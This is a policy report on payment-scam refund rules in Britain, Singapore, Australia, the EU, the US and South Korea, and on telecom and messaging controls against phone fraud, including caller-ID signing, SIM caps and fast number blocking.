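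One firm outside the code said the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in a programme that its chief executive had ordered. The firm had added machine-learning models, payment holds, checks on incoming money and clearer warnings, and its losses were about 50 percent below its forecast.

### What happened to losses

Frontier Economics collected monthly data from payment firms for April 2023 to September 2025. Its main results are based on 19 firms that handled 95 percent of Faster Payments, with their figures scaled up to the whole market. It compared April to December 2023 with the first year of the rule, October 2024 to September 2025. It left out the months in between because firms may have begun to prepare once the final rules came out in December 2023. Scam losses peak every summer, so it used a regression to adjust for June to September.

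Scam losses were about 21 percent lower after the rule, a drop equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month. Because people were also sending more money through the system, losses fell further as a share of the total, from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent.

The drop in value is far too large to be random monthly variation. That does not show that the rule caused it, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no unaffected group for comparison. Other measures also changed over the same period. The British law that lets banks hold suspicious payments for longer came into force on 30 October 2024, three weeks after the refund rule, according to the Frontier Economics technical report. The regulator also extended checks on the name of the receiving account to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024, although the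 largest banks had used them since 2020.

The differences between firms are better evidence. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23 percent and some made no cut. On outgoing payments, the five firms with the worst records cut their rates by 43 to 88 percent, while changes at the five best ranged from a 36 percent fall to a 64 percent rise. Firms outside the old code tended to have the worst records, and they also had the most to lose under the new rule.

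Some of this would have happened anyway. A firm with an unusually bad nine months tends to have better figures afterwards even if it changes nothing, and firms with weak controls had easier improvements to make. But before the rule, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as the best ones. A run of bad months alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Together with the interviews, the gap makes it likely that the rule caused a good part of the fall, though nobody can say how much.

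### What the £73 million leaves out

The rule cost payment firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. The estimate is based on figures from 17 firms, which found it hard to separate the rule's cost from what they would have spent anyway. Frontier Economics subtracts this cost from £73 million to get its headline net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

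Customers gain £34 million of the £73 million, which they would previously have lost without a refund. The banks would have refunded the other £39 million, but a higher refund rate on the remaining scams cost them about the same amount, so their total refund bill stayed about the same. The effect varied widely between firms. One firm's refunds rose by £18 million a year, and another's fell by £14 million.

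The headline 21 percent also leaves out scams that moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on payments to foreign accounts were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Most people Frontier Economics interviewed believed fraudsters had shifted at least some of their activity. Losses through crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same two years, but they had been growing since the second quarter of 2023, and most firms already counted them in the data behind the headline figure.

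Investment scams pose a different problem because victims can take a long time to notice them. To make its comparison fair, Frontier Economics counted only losses reported within six months, which had made up about 80 percent of the money in 2023. Refundee, a claims company, found an average delay of 18 months across 594 investment cases it had handled. Its clients may be slower than most victims, but the rule normally requires a report within 13 months, so many people with similar delays would be too late for a refund, and the evaluation would not count their losses.

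Frontier Economics then recalculated the net benefit. It added £18 million a year by assuming that late-reported scams fell as much as the others, and subtracted £39 million by assuming that the rule caused the entire rise in losses abroad. The result ranges from a net loss of £4 million to a net gain of £8 million. If late-reported scams did fall as much as the others, the rule would produce a net loss only if it caused more than £35 million of the rise abroad, even at the higher cost estimate. If they did not fall at all, about £17 million would be enough at that cost.

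Frontier Economics thinks the true benefit is still positive, because online payments and AI would probably have increased losses without the rule. That is a plausible judgement, but nobody can observe what losses would have been without the rule. The estimate also leaves out the distress victims were spared and the delays honest customers faced.

The number of scam payments began to rise again in spring and summer 2025. Most of the increase came from low-value scams, such as selling goods that never arrive, and some fraudsters seem to have split one large payment into several small ones.

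Opponents of refunds cite a very different result. ZDNet Korea's *"보이스피싱 돈은 은행서 빠졌는데, 배상은 통신사가?"* (2026) reports that Noh Jin-hong, a lawyer at the South Korean firm Shin & Kim, told a seminar held by the country's phone companies that British losses rose by 19 percent in 2025, to £576 million, after refunds became compulsory. The figure matches the one from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, which counts a scam in the year a bank closes the claim. Many claims closed in 2025 came from scams before October 2024. The total also includes about £116 million that went abroad or through other payment systems.

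When Frontier Economics sorted its own data by claim date and excluded investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed, so the 19 percent figure is poor evidence that the rule failed. But the evaluation also cannot show that the rule reduced investment scams, which are among the most expensive.

### Why there are three refund rates

Officials and consultants quote 65, 88 and 97 percent as the British refund rate, and each figure has a different base.

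Firms refunded 65 percent of all confirmed scam losses, up from 54 percent before the rule. Most firms included payments that the rule does not cover, such as transfers to crypto exchanges, which lowers the figure. This is the only one of the three figures that can be compared with earlier years.

The 88 percent comes from the regulator's dashboard. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) puts the total at £316 million since the rule began. According to Frontier Economics, the 88 percent rate excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. If the 88 and 65 percent figures are both right, firms considered about a quarter of all the money lost ineligible, since 65 is roughly three quarters of 88. The fraction is approximate because the two datasets differ.

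In July 2026 the Payment Systems Regulator announced that firms were refunding 97 percent of claims within the policy's scope. The announcement does not define which claims this includes, but the figure probably covers only those that had already passed the firms' checks. It cannot cover every claim submitted for assessment, because in the first quarter of 2026 customers reported 86,500 of these and firms closed only 58,400 as reimbursable. The figure also gives small and large losses equal weight, so the £85,000 limit on refunds hardly affects it.

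For a victim who wants to know the chance of getting the money back, 65 percent is the most useful of the three rates, but the chance depends heavily on the bank. Among firms that had signed the old code, the rate ranged from 48 to 94 percent, and among the others from 21 to 45 percent. Part of the gap comes from how firms record claims and which scams their customers fall for, and part comes from firms' discretion. One firm rejected over a quarter of claims for the customer's lack of caution, while others rejected none for that reason. The regulator planned to consult before the end of 2026 on making firms apply the rule more consistently. None of the three rates includes victims who never ask for a refund, and in a January 2025 survey only half of victims had asked for one.

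Most of the money refunded to victims comes from banks rather than the gangs. Sending firms recovered only 16 percent of the value of reimbursable claims, and recovered some or all of the money in 28 percent of cases. There are no earlier figures to show whether this improved. A refund therefore compensates the victim but does not reduce the gang's income unless the cost leads the bank to stop later scam payments.

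### Do refunds make customers careless?

Critics of compulsory refunds warn of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the loss. Customers might ignore warnings because they expect the bank to pay. They might also claim refunds for money they never lost, either by inventing a scam or by working with a gang.

The British evidence so far shows little carelessness by customers and few made-up claims. Firms rejected about 3 percent of claims by value because the customer had not been cautious enough, and only 0.5 percent because the customer had made them up. In the first quarter of 2026 they rejected around 1,700 claims for lack of caution, or 2 percent, below the four-quarter average of about 2,200.

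The number of rejected claims depends on what banks can prove. Firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of caution was hard to use even when they believed a customer had been careless. A few also suspected that false claims had increased but lacked the evidence to refuse them. Rejections could therefore be low even if carelessness and false claims were common.

More convincing evidence is that only 24 percent of consumers knew the policy existed, since people cannot become careless because of a refund they haven't heard of. But the first year is a weak test, because awareness could grow. The change was also small for many customers, since the large banks had refunded most losses under the voluntary code for years. A country that goes from almost no refunds to nearly full ones might see a stronger reaction.

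The prospect of reimbursement is also less likely to make people careless about phone fraud than about doubtful investments or bargains from unknown sellers. Someone who believes a prosecutor is about to arrest them is acting out of fear and doesn't think they are risking their money.

### Paying only for a breach

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which requires the 12-hour wait after a customer activates a new security token, makes a firm pay only if it breached one of a short list of duties. Phone companies' duties are technical and concern text messages. According to South Korea's phone companies' association, as reported in iNews24's *통신업계 "보이스피싱 배상책임?⋯통신사가 불법 감청하란 얘기"* (2026), the bank pays the whole loss if it breached a duty, the phone company pays if it breached a duty and the bank did not, and the customer bears the loss if both complied.

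The framework covers only cases in which a message impersonating an organisation leads the victim to a fake website, and a thief uses the details collected there to make an unauthorised transfer. It excludes voice phishing and any scam in which the victim makes the payment, so it wouldn't help most of the people whose cases this report has described.

When duties are listed, a firm knows in advance what it must do, and a phone company can obey a rule about text messages without knowing anything about a customer's bank account. But the framework gives firms no reason to do more than the list requires. If scammers find a way around the listed duties, victims bear the losses until the authorities rewrite the list.

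Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act, which became law in February 2025, spreads duties more widely. It allows the government to designate whole sectors, starting with banks, phone companies and digital platforms such as social media. Only once the government has designated a sector must its firms take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with fines of up to about A$50 million for serious failures. Victims get no automatic refund, but they can seek compensation through a complaints process if a firm did not meet its obligations, and several firms may have to share the cost.

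The European Union has taken a middle course. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that makes banks liable if they fail to use proper fraud prevention. A bank must also refund a customer whom a scammer deceived by posing as that bank. If a platform knew about fraudulent content and left it up, the bank can recover the refund from the platform. Someone deceived by a fake police officer would not get the automatic refund, and could recover the loss from the bank only if it had failed in its own duties. The new duties start after a transition period and did not yet apply in late 2026.

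Britain, by contrast, puts all the refund cost on payment firms, although much of the fraud starts elsewhere. Online platforms were the starting point for 69 percent of authorised payment scams by number and 30 percent by value. Calls and texts accounted for 12 percent by number but 31 percent by value, so the average scam that began with a call or text took nearly six times as much money as one that began on a platform. A rule that covers platforms but not phone companies would therefore miss an important part of the problem.

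In the United States, Regulation E protects customers only against unauthorised transfers. These include transfers by a thief who tricked the customer into giving up a password or code, so a bank may have to refund the customer if the thief sends the money but not if the thief persuades the customer to send it. Zelle, a payment network owned by large American banks, has required its members to refund some impersonation scams since 2023, but under its own rules rather than federal law. The federal consumer finance regulator sued the network's operator and three banks over fraud in December 2024 and dropped the case in March 2025.

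| Place | When a firm pays | Victim who personally pays a fake prosecutor | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | unless the claim is outside the rule or an exception applies | up to £85,000, if the money went to a British mule account | in force since October 2024 |
| Singapore | if a bank or phone company breached a listed duty | no refund under the framework | in force since December 2024 |
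| Australia | if a bank, phone company or platform failed in its duties | possible compensation | law since 2025, applies sector by sector |
| European Union | if the bank failed in its duties or the scammer posed as the bank | possible compensation | agreed in 2025, not yet applying |
| United States | if somebody else made the transfer | mostly no protection | existing federal law |
| South Korea, proposed | unless the bank proves an exemption | up to a cap of between 10 and 50 million won | bills before the National Assembly |

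### South Korea's no-fault bill

South Korean banks already have a voluntary scheme for compensating victims, but it pays very little. *Top lenders cover only 10% of voice phishing losses* (Choi, 2025) reports that customers brought 173 cases to the five largest banks between January and August 2025. The banks excluded 60, for reasons such as the customer having made the transfer voluntarily. They reviewed 92 and paid in 18, covering 142 million won of the 638 million won lost in those 18 cases, or 22 percent.

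A committee at each bank scores the customer's responsibility and the bank's prevention work, each from 0 to 3. In one type of case, scammers posed as the victim's child and persuaded the victim to install a malicious app and enter account details. The victim got the worst score, 3, for gross negligence, so this method treats being deceived as evidence against the victim. The bank got 1 for gaps in its fraud detection system, and the victim received 10 percent of the loss.

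Fault is also hard to prove outside the banks' committees. Edaily's *해킹에 피싱까지 당해도 배상 막막…무과실 배상책임 도입 힘받나* (2026) reports that customers who lose money after a data leak struggle to get compensation because they can rarely show which leak the gang's information came from.

Two bills from the ruling Democratic Party would remove the need to prove fault. The Korea Times' *Financial firms warn mandatory voice phishing compensation could backfire* reports that one caps compensation at 50 million won per case and the other sets a minimum of 10 million. *Banks face full liability for voice phishing compensation* (Park, 2026) describes a blueprint that the Financial Services Commission sent to the National Assembly in July 2026. The victim's bank and the bank that held the mule account would each pay half. The government would set the cap between 10 million won (about $6,900) and 50 million won. To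 refuse payment, a bank would have to show that the customer was negligent or knowingly took part, or that another exemption applied. Continuing with a transfer after repeated warnings could count against the customer.

Even the highest cap in the Korean proposal is below the average loss of about 54 million won in 2025, whereas Britain's cap is higher than 99 percent of reimbursable claims. The Korean proposal would help many victims of smaller thefts but give little to someone who lost their life savings. A court ordered Mr C's bank to pay 461 million won. Under the proposal, he could have received at most 50 million, and the bank might have refused even that because he kept making payments after it warned him.

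The banks' first objection is cost. The Korea Times' *Banks push back against proposed no-fault compensation for voice phishing victims* reports that authorities estimate financial firms would pay about 281 billion won a year if compensation were capped at 50 million won. That is nearly two thirds of the 433.8 billion won in losses that the FSS recorded for 2025. Banks say customers would end up paying through higher fees or worse lending rates. They consider their own insurance more affordable. It typically covers up to 70 percent of a loss and pays no more than 10 million won.

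Banks also argue that they have no power to investigate crimes and therefore can't prove that a customer was negligent or working with a gang. The British experience supports this argument, since firms there found the standard of caution hard to use. It gives less support to the claim that many false refund requests would follow, though British firms may not have detected them. In March 2026, the National Assembly's National Policy Committee, which is considering the bills, also raised the risk of abuse and possible legal problems.

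The government has responded mainly by restating its reasons for no-fault liability. Lee Eog-weon, the commission's chairman, told the heads of the five largest financial groups that it would make the financial sector more accountable and give victims better relief. Officials argue that the scams have become too sophisticated for people to avoid by being careful. The blueprint's cap and exemptions partly address the banks' concerns about cost and abuse, but banks would still face the problem of investigating cases, because they would have to prove that an exemption applies.

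The banks want phone companies and the state to share the cost of refunds. The government's plans from August 2025 included tougher penalties for mobile carriers, but the refund proposal covers only financial firms. Phone companies reply that they can't see bank transfers and aren't allowed to listen to calls, so making them pay regardless of fault would push them towards illegal wiretapping. Noh added that South Korean losses had more than halved in 2026 without compulsory refunds, and that liability would not give phone companies the detection technology or legal powers they lack.

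The wiretapping argument is strong against no-fault liability for phone companies but much weaker against the Singaporean approach, because a company can block an unregistered sender without knowing what anyone said. The fall in Korean losses shows that other measures can work without refunds, but it doesn't show that refunds would add nothing. In mid-November 2026 the National Assembly was still discussing the bills.

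### Liability when scams are automated

Refund rules set a result for banks to aim for and let each bank choose its method. If automated callers learn to coach victims through security questions, the bank still owes the money, so it has a reason to find a better defence. The firm that built its programme around the British rule chose its own mixture of models, holds and warnings, and can change it quickly. An automated gang can more easily work around a list of duties like Singapore's, because it can test its script against measures that stay the same until the authorities change them.

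But a bank will spend only as much on prevention as it saves in refunds, and automation makes small thefts profitable. In the earlier example, an automated gang breaks even on about $480 per victim after the two controls, and a bank's call to a customer costs $5. If the call always stops a real fraud, it is worth making for a $480 theft when at least 1 percent of flagged payments are fraudulent. The victim's bank, however, saves only its half of the refund, $240, so calling saves it money only if at least 2.1 percent are fraudulent. Between those two rates, it is cheaper for the bank to let the theft happen and pay its half. The excess of up to £100 reduces the bank's saving further.

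The receiving bank may have even less reason to act. Frontier Economics found that one firm refunded low-value claims without collecting the receiving bank's half, presumably because it was not worth the effort. If that became common, a gang that automated its calls and took a few hundred pounds from each victim could use mule accounts at banks that paid none of the refunds. To prevent this, banks would have to automate collecting each other's share.

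More claims would also make the five-day limit harder to meet. Firms received 86,500 claims in the first quarter of 2026, and they must decide whether each scam was real. A language model could write convincing fake messages between a scammer and a supposed victim, which would make false claims easier to produce and harder to reject. But an invented scam still needs a real payment to a real account, and the receiving bank can at least examine who controls that account.

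The main weakness of the British rule is that it does not cover crypto purchases or transfers abroad, and automated coaching lets scammers cheaply guide victims through both. Extending refunds to these payments would close part of the gap, but the British authorities cannot make a bank in another country pay half. They could make the victim's bank pay the full refund, which would double its financial incentive to stop the transfer.

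## Caller identity, SIM cards and blocked numbers

Phone companies resist paying refunds because they can't see bank transfers or listen to calls, but they do carry the number that appears on the victim's screen, and a gang abroad depends on that number. Ofcom, the British telecom regulator, surveyed phone users in February 2026. According to its *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), 24 percent said they were likely to answer an unknown British mobile number, 17 percent a call with the number withheld, and 8 percent a foreign number with an unfamiliar country code. People may not do what they tell a survey, but the answers suggest that a local number makes someone about three times as likely to pick up, which would triple *a* in the profit formula.

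### How a call from abroad shows a local number

Every call carries two numbers. Phone companies use the Network Number to identify where the call comes from, and the recipient's screen shows the Presentation Number. They are usually the same, but a call centre that works for several businesses may legitimately show each client's number, so phone systems let callers change the Presentation Number. Spoofing uses this feature to show a false number.

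*Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither of the two signalling systems that set up calls checks whether the caller has a right to use the number, because the industry assumed that only trusted phone companies would connect calls. SS7, which dates from the 1970s, serves the older telephone network, and SIP serves internet calls. Internet calling now lets almost anyone place calls in bulk through a small provider, and a call may pass through several companies in different countries on its way to the victim.

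A gang can also call from a real local number by using a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards. The call travels over the internet to a box in the victim's country, and the box makes an ordinary mobile call from one of its cards. The relay devices that a man managed in the Busan case worked this way. Other gangs rent numbers from an internet telephone company. Checks for false numbers don't catch these calls, because the number on the screen is genuine.

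### Signed calls in the United States

Since June 2021 the United States has required phone companies to sign calls under a pair of standards known as STIR/SHAKEN. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the FCC, the American telecom regulator, describes the procedure. The company that puts a call on the network attaches a digital signature, the caller's number and a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and knows they have the right to use the number. A B means it knows only the customer. A C means it can vouch for neither, as with many calls from abroad. The recipient's phone company uses a public key to verify the signature, and can consider the grade when deciding whether to block or label the call.

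Americans received an average of 2.56 billion automated calls a month in 2025, the most since 2019, according to Altwlkany and colleagues. This is only indirect evidence about phone fraud, because the count includes many sales calls and leaves out gangs that use live callers.

One reason is that the signature often gets lost, because signing works only on internet-based networks and an older link anywhere along the route strips the signature out. TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, found that 85 percent of traffic between the largest American phone companies carried a signature in 2025, but only 17.5 percent of traffic between smaller ones did. Across the hundreds of providers that use one company's software, a record 54.8 percent of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026, up from 38.0 percent in September 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August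 2026* (2026).

Phone companies could send the signature separately over the internet and match it to the call on arrival, a method that *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) examines. The FCC has proposed giving companies with older networks two years to upgrade them or adopt such a method, as Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains.

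Even if every call were signed, it would still matter which companies did the signing. In August 2026, 1.6 percent of A-grade calls were robocalls, compared with 7.8 percent of C-grade calls. The grades therefore help somewhat to identify robocalls, but a company that blocked every C-grade call would block about twelve other calls for each robocall. Given the number of calls at each grade, roughly two in five signed robocalls had an A. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71 percent of the calls they signed.

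Some of these companies may be lying. Others can honestly give a fraudster an A, because the grade covers the customer's right to use the number, not what the customer says on the phone. A gang that rents a number in a shell company's name has that right, and so does the holder of a SIM card in a SIM box.

A small number of phone companies let most of these calls through. One analysis submitted to the FCC attributed 80 percent of the illegal calls it examined to 25 carriers, while 10,872 providers had filed in the FCC's database by April 2026. In May 2026 the FCC proposed making every phone company check the ownership and record of the companies it accepts calls from, and act against those that pass on illegal calls. These checks would also address calls from rented numbers, which signing alone cannot do.

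### Refusing calls from abroad in Britain

Britain uses a simpler test for calls from abroad. Landlines stay in one place, so a call from abroad that shows a British landline number is probably fake. When the phone company BT began blocking such calls voluntarily, it stopped up to a million a day in the first month. Ofcom made this standard practice from January 2025, with a few exceptions for legitimate uses. Phone companies also block calls that show numbers banks and public bodies use only to receive calls.

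These figures count calls, not frauds prevented. Scammers could also switch to displaying British mobile numbers, which Ofcom had exempted so that people abroad could still ring home. When a traveller calls over a foreign 4G or 5G network, the call normally passes through their British operator, which can confirm the number. A call over 2G or 3G may enter Britain through a gateway company that has no way to check the number.

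In early 2026, Ofcom asked the mobile operators how many calls entered their networks from abroad showing British mobile numbers. The total was about six times the number of calls they knew to be genuine, and individual operators' estimates ranged from four to thirteen times. Some of the excess came from legitimate internet-based mobile numbers, but Ofcom thinks it very likely that some gangs switched from spoofing landline numbers to spoofing mobile numbers.

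From 15 July 2027, the first British company to handle such a call should withhold the number unless the call arrived by a route that verifies it, but the call will still go through. If people behave as they told the survey, the gang would lose about 30 percent of its answered calls but would still reach twice as many people as it would by showing an unfamiliar foreign number. People may become more wary of withheld numbers once gangs use them more. Operators in Poland, Oman and Saudi Arabia can check whether the customer is abroad while the call is coming in, which could justify refusing the call if the customer is not. Ofcom found that Britain lacked the shared system needed for this check.

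### Approved senders of text messages

Businesses can send texts under a name instead of a number, which also lets a scammer use a bank's name. Singapore made organisations register these names. Since 31 January 2023, texts from unregistered names have carried the label "Likely-SCAM", according to *Anti Scam Measures*, a page from IMDA, the country's telecom regulator.

IMDA reports that scam cases involving texts fell by 70 percent in the three months after registration became compulsory. Three months is a short period, but later figures also show a decline. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), reports a 65 percent fall in scams that began with a text between 2024 and 2025, compared with a 19 percent fall in those that began with a call. All Singapore government agencies have sent their texts under the single name "gov.sg" since July 2024, and the ministry has found no scam texts sent under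 that name.

A register suits texts because relatively few organisations need a sender name. Nearly 4,000 had registered by December 2023. Calls have no comparable list, since anyone may make them, but the police were due to begin testing a special prefix for official calls in November 2026. A prefix helps only if phone companies can stop gangs from spoofing it, and it can't protect someone whose phone already has an app that reroutes calls.

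The Singapore Police Force reports that scammers posing as couriers now send messages through Apple's iMessage, which doesn't use the SMS register. Altwlkany and colleagues note that text scams in the Philippines decreased in 2025, while scam calls rose by 78 percent in the third quarter. The totals may have changed for other reasons, but both cases fit a pattern of scammers moving to channels with weaker checks.

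Britain will require similar checks on business sender names from July 2027. New rules will also apply to messages between individuals from 18 January 2027, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2026), a law firm's blog. Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers and protect consumers and businesses* (2026) says that mobile companies will have to limit how many messages a pay-as-you-go SIM can send, which restricts the use a gang gets from each card.

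### SIM registration and China's 2022 law

A cap on SIM cards limits how many real numbers one person can supply to a gang. The NPC Standing Committee's *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022), in force since 1 December 2022, combines a cap, whose size is left to the government, with compulsory real-name registration. It also bans unauthorised devices that hold SIM cards in bulk and equipment for changing the displayed number.

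The law places duties on three industries, so that a gang should face a check whenever it calls, collects money, or sets up a website or chat account.

| Industry | Checks on customers | Duties when something looks suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom companies | real identity for every SIM, a cap per person, risk checks for SIMs in connected devices | check the user again or suspend the card, block and trace altered numbers |
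| Banks and payment companies | identity checks, a cap on accounts, checks on who owns a company | verify, delay or restrict payments |
| Internet services | real identity for messaging, hosting, domain names and advertising | check the account again, restrict or close it, pass leads to the authorities |

Telecom companies must also show users which country or region a call comes from. Banks may collect technical details such as internet addresses when they investigate an unusual transaction, but need the customer's permission to use them for anything other than fighting fraud. Zhong Lun's *New Law Against Telecom and Online Fraud*, a law firm's commentary, notes that an earlier rule had already limited customers to four accounts per commercial bank, and that payment companies set their own caps.

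For minor breaches, a company in any of these industries may receive a warning or a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Serious breaches carry fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and the authorities can close part of the business or revoke its licence. Managers can also be fined up to 200,000 yuan personally. Fines this size are small for a national phone company, so the threat to its licence and the fines for managers probably matter more. A company that breaks the law and causes a loss is also liable in civil law, so victims may have a claim, but refunds are not automatic.

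People who take part in fraud or help with it face criminal charges, or up to 15 days' detention and a fine if their conduct falls short of a crime. Selling, renting or lending a SIM card or bank account carries a fine of one to ten times the proceeds, or up to 200,000 yuan if the person earned little or nothing. In serious cases, the person also faces up to 15 days' detention. China may also bar convicted fraudsters from leaving the country for six months to three years after their sentence. The law lets people appeal against restrictions on their cards and accounts, but Luo Ye, who lent his bank card eight months after the law took effect, didn't know how to appeal.

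Chinese authorities reported intercepting 2.75 billion fraudulent calls and 2.28 billion suspicious texts in 2023, according to Altwlkany and colleagues. The figures do not show how many others got through or how much the SIM cap contributed. The law came after many gangs had left for Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, as Sixth Tone's *China's Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law Comes Into Effect* describes. They can still use Chinese numbers from there if someone in China supplies the cards and runs the equipment.

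Singapore has tightened its caps on SIM cards per person in stages. Since 2014 a person has been allowed to register at most three prepaid SIMs. In April 2024 the government limited contract SIMs to ten per phone company, and in February 2026 it lowered the limit to ten across all companies. The authorities cut off 105,000 lines linked to scams in 2025 and another 77,500 in the first half of 2026. Better detection may explain the faster pace, but gangs were clearly still obtaining large numbers of lines, even though a cap of ten means they must find more people to supply them.

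### Suspending a number within minutes

South Korea's emergency blocking system is meant to shorten the time a gang can use a number. Since November 2025, the police, the Korea Internet & Security Agency, the three main mobile companies and Samsung have jointly imposed seven-day suspensions on numbers used in voice phishing. The block takes effect within 10 minutes of a report, compared with an average of two to three days before. *Voice phishing incidents decline for 10th consecutive month…Losses down by 43%* reports that the partners had blocked 115,088 numbers by the end of summer 2026. That is somewhat under 400 a day.

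The block stops incoming calls as well as outgoing ones. This matters for gangs like the one in Qingdao, which sent false payment notices and waited for victims to call. Once the number is blocked, anyone who reads the notice and calls can't reach the gang.

A temporary block also makes it easier to act before an investigation is complete. But if a gang has spoofed someone else's number, or someone has made a false report, the real user could lose the line for a week, which is a serious problem for a small business. Users should therefore be able to restore the line sooner by proving that the report was wrong.

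The number of blocks shows that the system works at scale, but it doesn't measure how many frauds the system prevents. National losses fell over the same period, but several other controls were also taking effect. A gang with spare numbers can replace a blocked one, so the system's value depends on how much a replacement costs and how many people the gang can call before it needs another.

### Why numbers matter more to an automated gang

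A gang that uses AI callers saves on wages but still has to buy phone numbers, which cost $20 each in the earlier example. Suppose each number makes 240 calls in an eight-hour working day and one in 200 people called reports the number. The gang makes 200 calls on average before the first report, then keeps calling until the block takes effect. The number lasts about 800 calls if the block takes two and a half days, and about 205 if it takes ten minutes.

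The table applies this to the two gangs in the earlier example, after banks have delayed more payments and frozen accounts faster. The human call centre then makes a profit of 10 cents per contact, and the automated one makes $2.00. All the values are invented.

| Time to block and share of people who report | Calls per number | Number cost per contact | Human gang's profit | Automated gang's profit |
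|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days, one in 200 | 800 | 2.5 cents | 7.5 cents | $1.98 |
| 10 minutes, one in 200 | 205 | 9.8 cents | about zero | $1.90 |
| 10 minutes, one in 20 | 25 | 80 cents | loss of 70 cents | $1.20 |

Faster blocking makes the human call centre unprofitable but barely affects the automated one. Once numbers are blocked within ten minutes of a report, the gang gets nearly all its use from a number before the first report, so the authorities gain more from earlier reports than from cutting the ten minutes to five. Phones that detect a suspicious call could report it before the owner realises what has happened. Even then, with 25 calls per number, a number would have to cost $50 to eliminate the automated gang's profit.

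Blocking speed still matters if the gang uses internet numbers that can carry many calls at once. If one number carries twenty calls at a time, blocking it after two and a half days would allow about 12,200 calls, and blocking it after ten minutes would allow about 300. Phone companies could also block a number because it is making twenty calls at once, without waiting for a report.

Caps on SIM cards become more useful when blocking is fast. The automated gang that contacted 190,000 people a month would need about 240 numbers if each were blocked after 800 calls, and 7,600 if each were blocked after 25. With a cap of ten cards per person, it would need 24 suppliers in the first case and 760 in the second. Recruiting 760 people takes work and gives the police more chances to find someone who knows the gang.

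Scammers could get around the cap on SIM cards by renting internet numbers. Altwlkany and colleagues note that programming assistants now help people without technical training use commercial calling services, and that unanswered calls cost nothing. If an AI agent can open a business account and rent hundreds of numbers in an afternoon, the cap will achieve little unless telephone providers check business customers just as strictly.

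As the earlier example showed, an automated gang can survive a steep fall in the share of people who answer. If both gangs had to show foreign numbers and only a third as many people picked up, then with the two bank controls in place, the human call centre would lose $1.30 per contact and the automated one would still make 60 cents.

### Messaging and video apps

Once the victim has answered, the gang can move the conversation to an app. Altwlkany and colleagues report that calls from abroad made up about 80 percent of fraud calls in Japan in the first half of 2025, and that the callers typically directed victims to a video chat on the messaging app LINE. The gang needs the phone number for only a few minutes, so suspending it afterwards doesn't end the conversation. Ofcom's rules on spoofed numbers don't cover WhatsApp voice or video calls.

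Many scams begin on messaging platforms or social media rather than with a phone call. In Singapore, messaging platforms were the first point of contact in 27.6 percent of scam cases in the first half of 2026, and social media in 26.7 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for phone calls. The police disrupted 37,500 WhatsApp lines over those six months, compared with 47,500 mobile lines. South Korean police blocked more than 53,000 social media accounts in 2026.

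Messaging apps commonly use a phone number to register an account, so controls on SIM cards can still have some effect. China's law requires internet companies to recheck accounts linked to SIM cards that appear in fraud cases and, where the risk warrants it, to close them or block new registrations. Without such a rule, a gang could open an account with a number and keep using the account after the phone company suspends the number.

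Singapore has gone further in placing duties directly on the apps. The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Online Messaging and Conferencing Services* (2026) took effect on 17 August 2026. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Tightens Online Safety Measures* (2026), designated services must get a user's consent before an unknown contact can start a chat, show risk warnings on messages and calls from unfamiliar accounts, and offer tools for blocking unknown numbers. They have until 31 January 2027 to comply. The government has also proposed penalties of up to S$10 million for services that break the codes and issued separate directives to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation.

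The consent requirement should make mass contact harder, because a stranger can no longer open a chat just by sending a message. A gang using automation could still send many requests, and a few people would accept. To do so, it would need many accounts that look genuine, which cost money, as phone numbers do.

The rule offers much less protection when the message comes from the account of someone the victim knows. In the first half of 2026, Singapore police recorded 391 cases in which scammers took over a WhatsApp account and wrote to its owner's contacts, often asking for an emergency loan. Those contacts had already accepted the owner, and the account belonged to a real person with a real number. To catch the scam, WhatsApp would have to detect the takeover, or the victim would have to call the friend to check.

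## Warning people during the call

A gang can hide behind a genuine SIM card or a friend's hijacked account, but it still has to talk about money. Software on the victim's phone can listen for that and warn the victim during the call. In the profit formula, an effective warning lowers b, the chance that a person who answers agrees to pay.

### How a phone judges a live call

In the usual method, speech recognition transcribes the call as it happens, and a model compares the growing transcript with known scams to give it a risk score. The phone alerts its owner once the score passes a set level. Fake-prosecutor calls suit this method because the callers rarely change the order of their script. Many honest callers mention a bank account, but very few ask whether the person knows a certain suspect and then ask for the account balance.

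Asia Business Daily's *AI Filters Voice Phishing and Spam"... Samsung Galaxy Adds New Security Features* reports that Samsung trained its model on about 30,000 items of voice phishing data from the police and the National Forensic Service, the state crime laboratory. The phone analyzes calls itself and sends nothing to outside servers. If a call from a number outside the owner's contacts looks like a scam, the phone vibrates or shows a message, according to *AI 기능 고도화하는 삼성폰…카톡 이용한 보이스피싱도 잡는다* (김, 2026).

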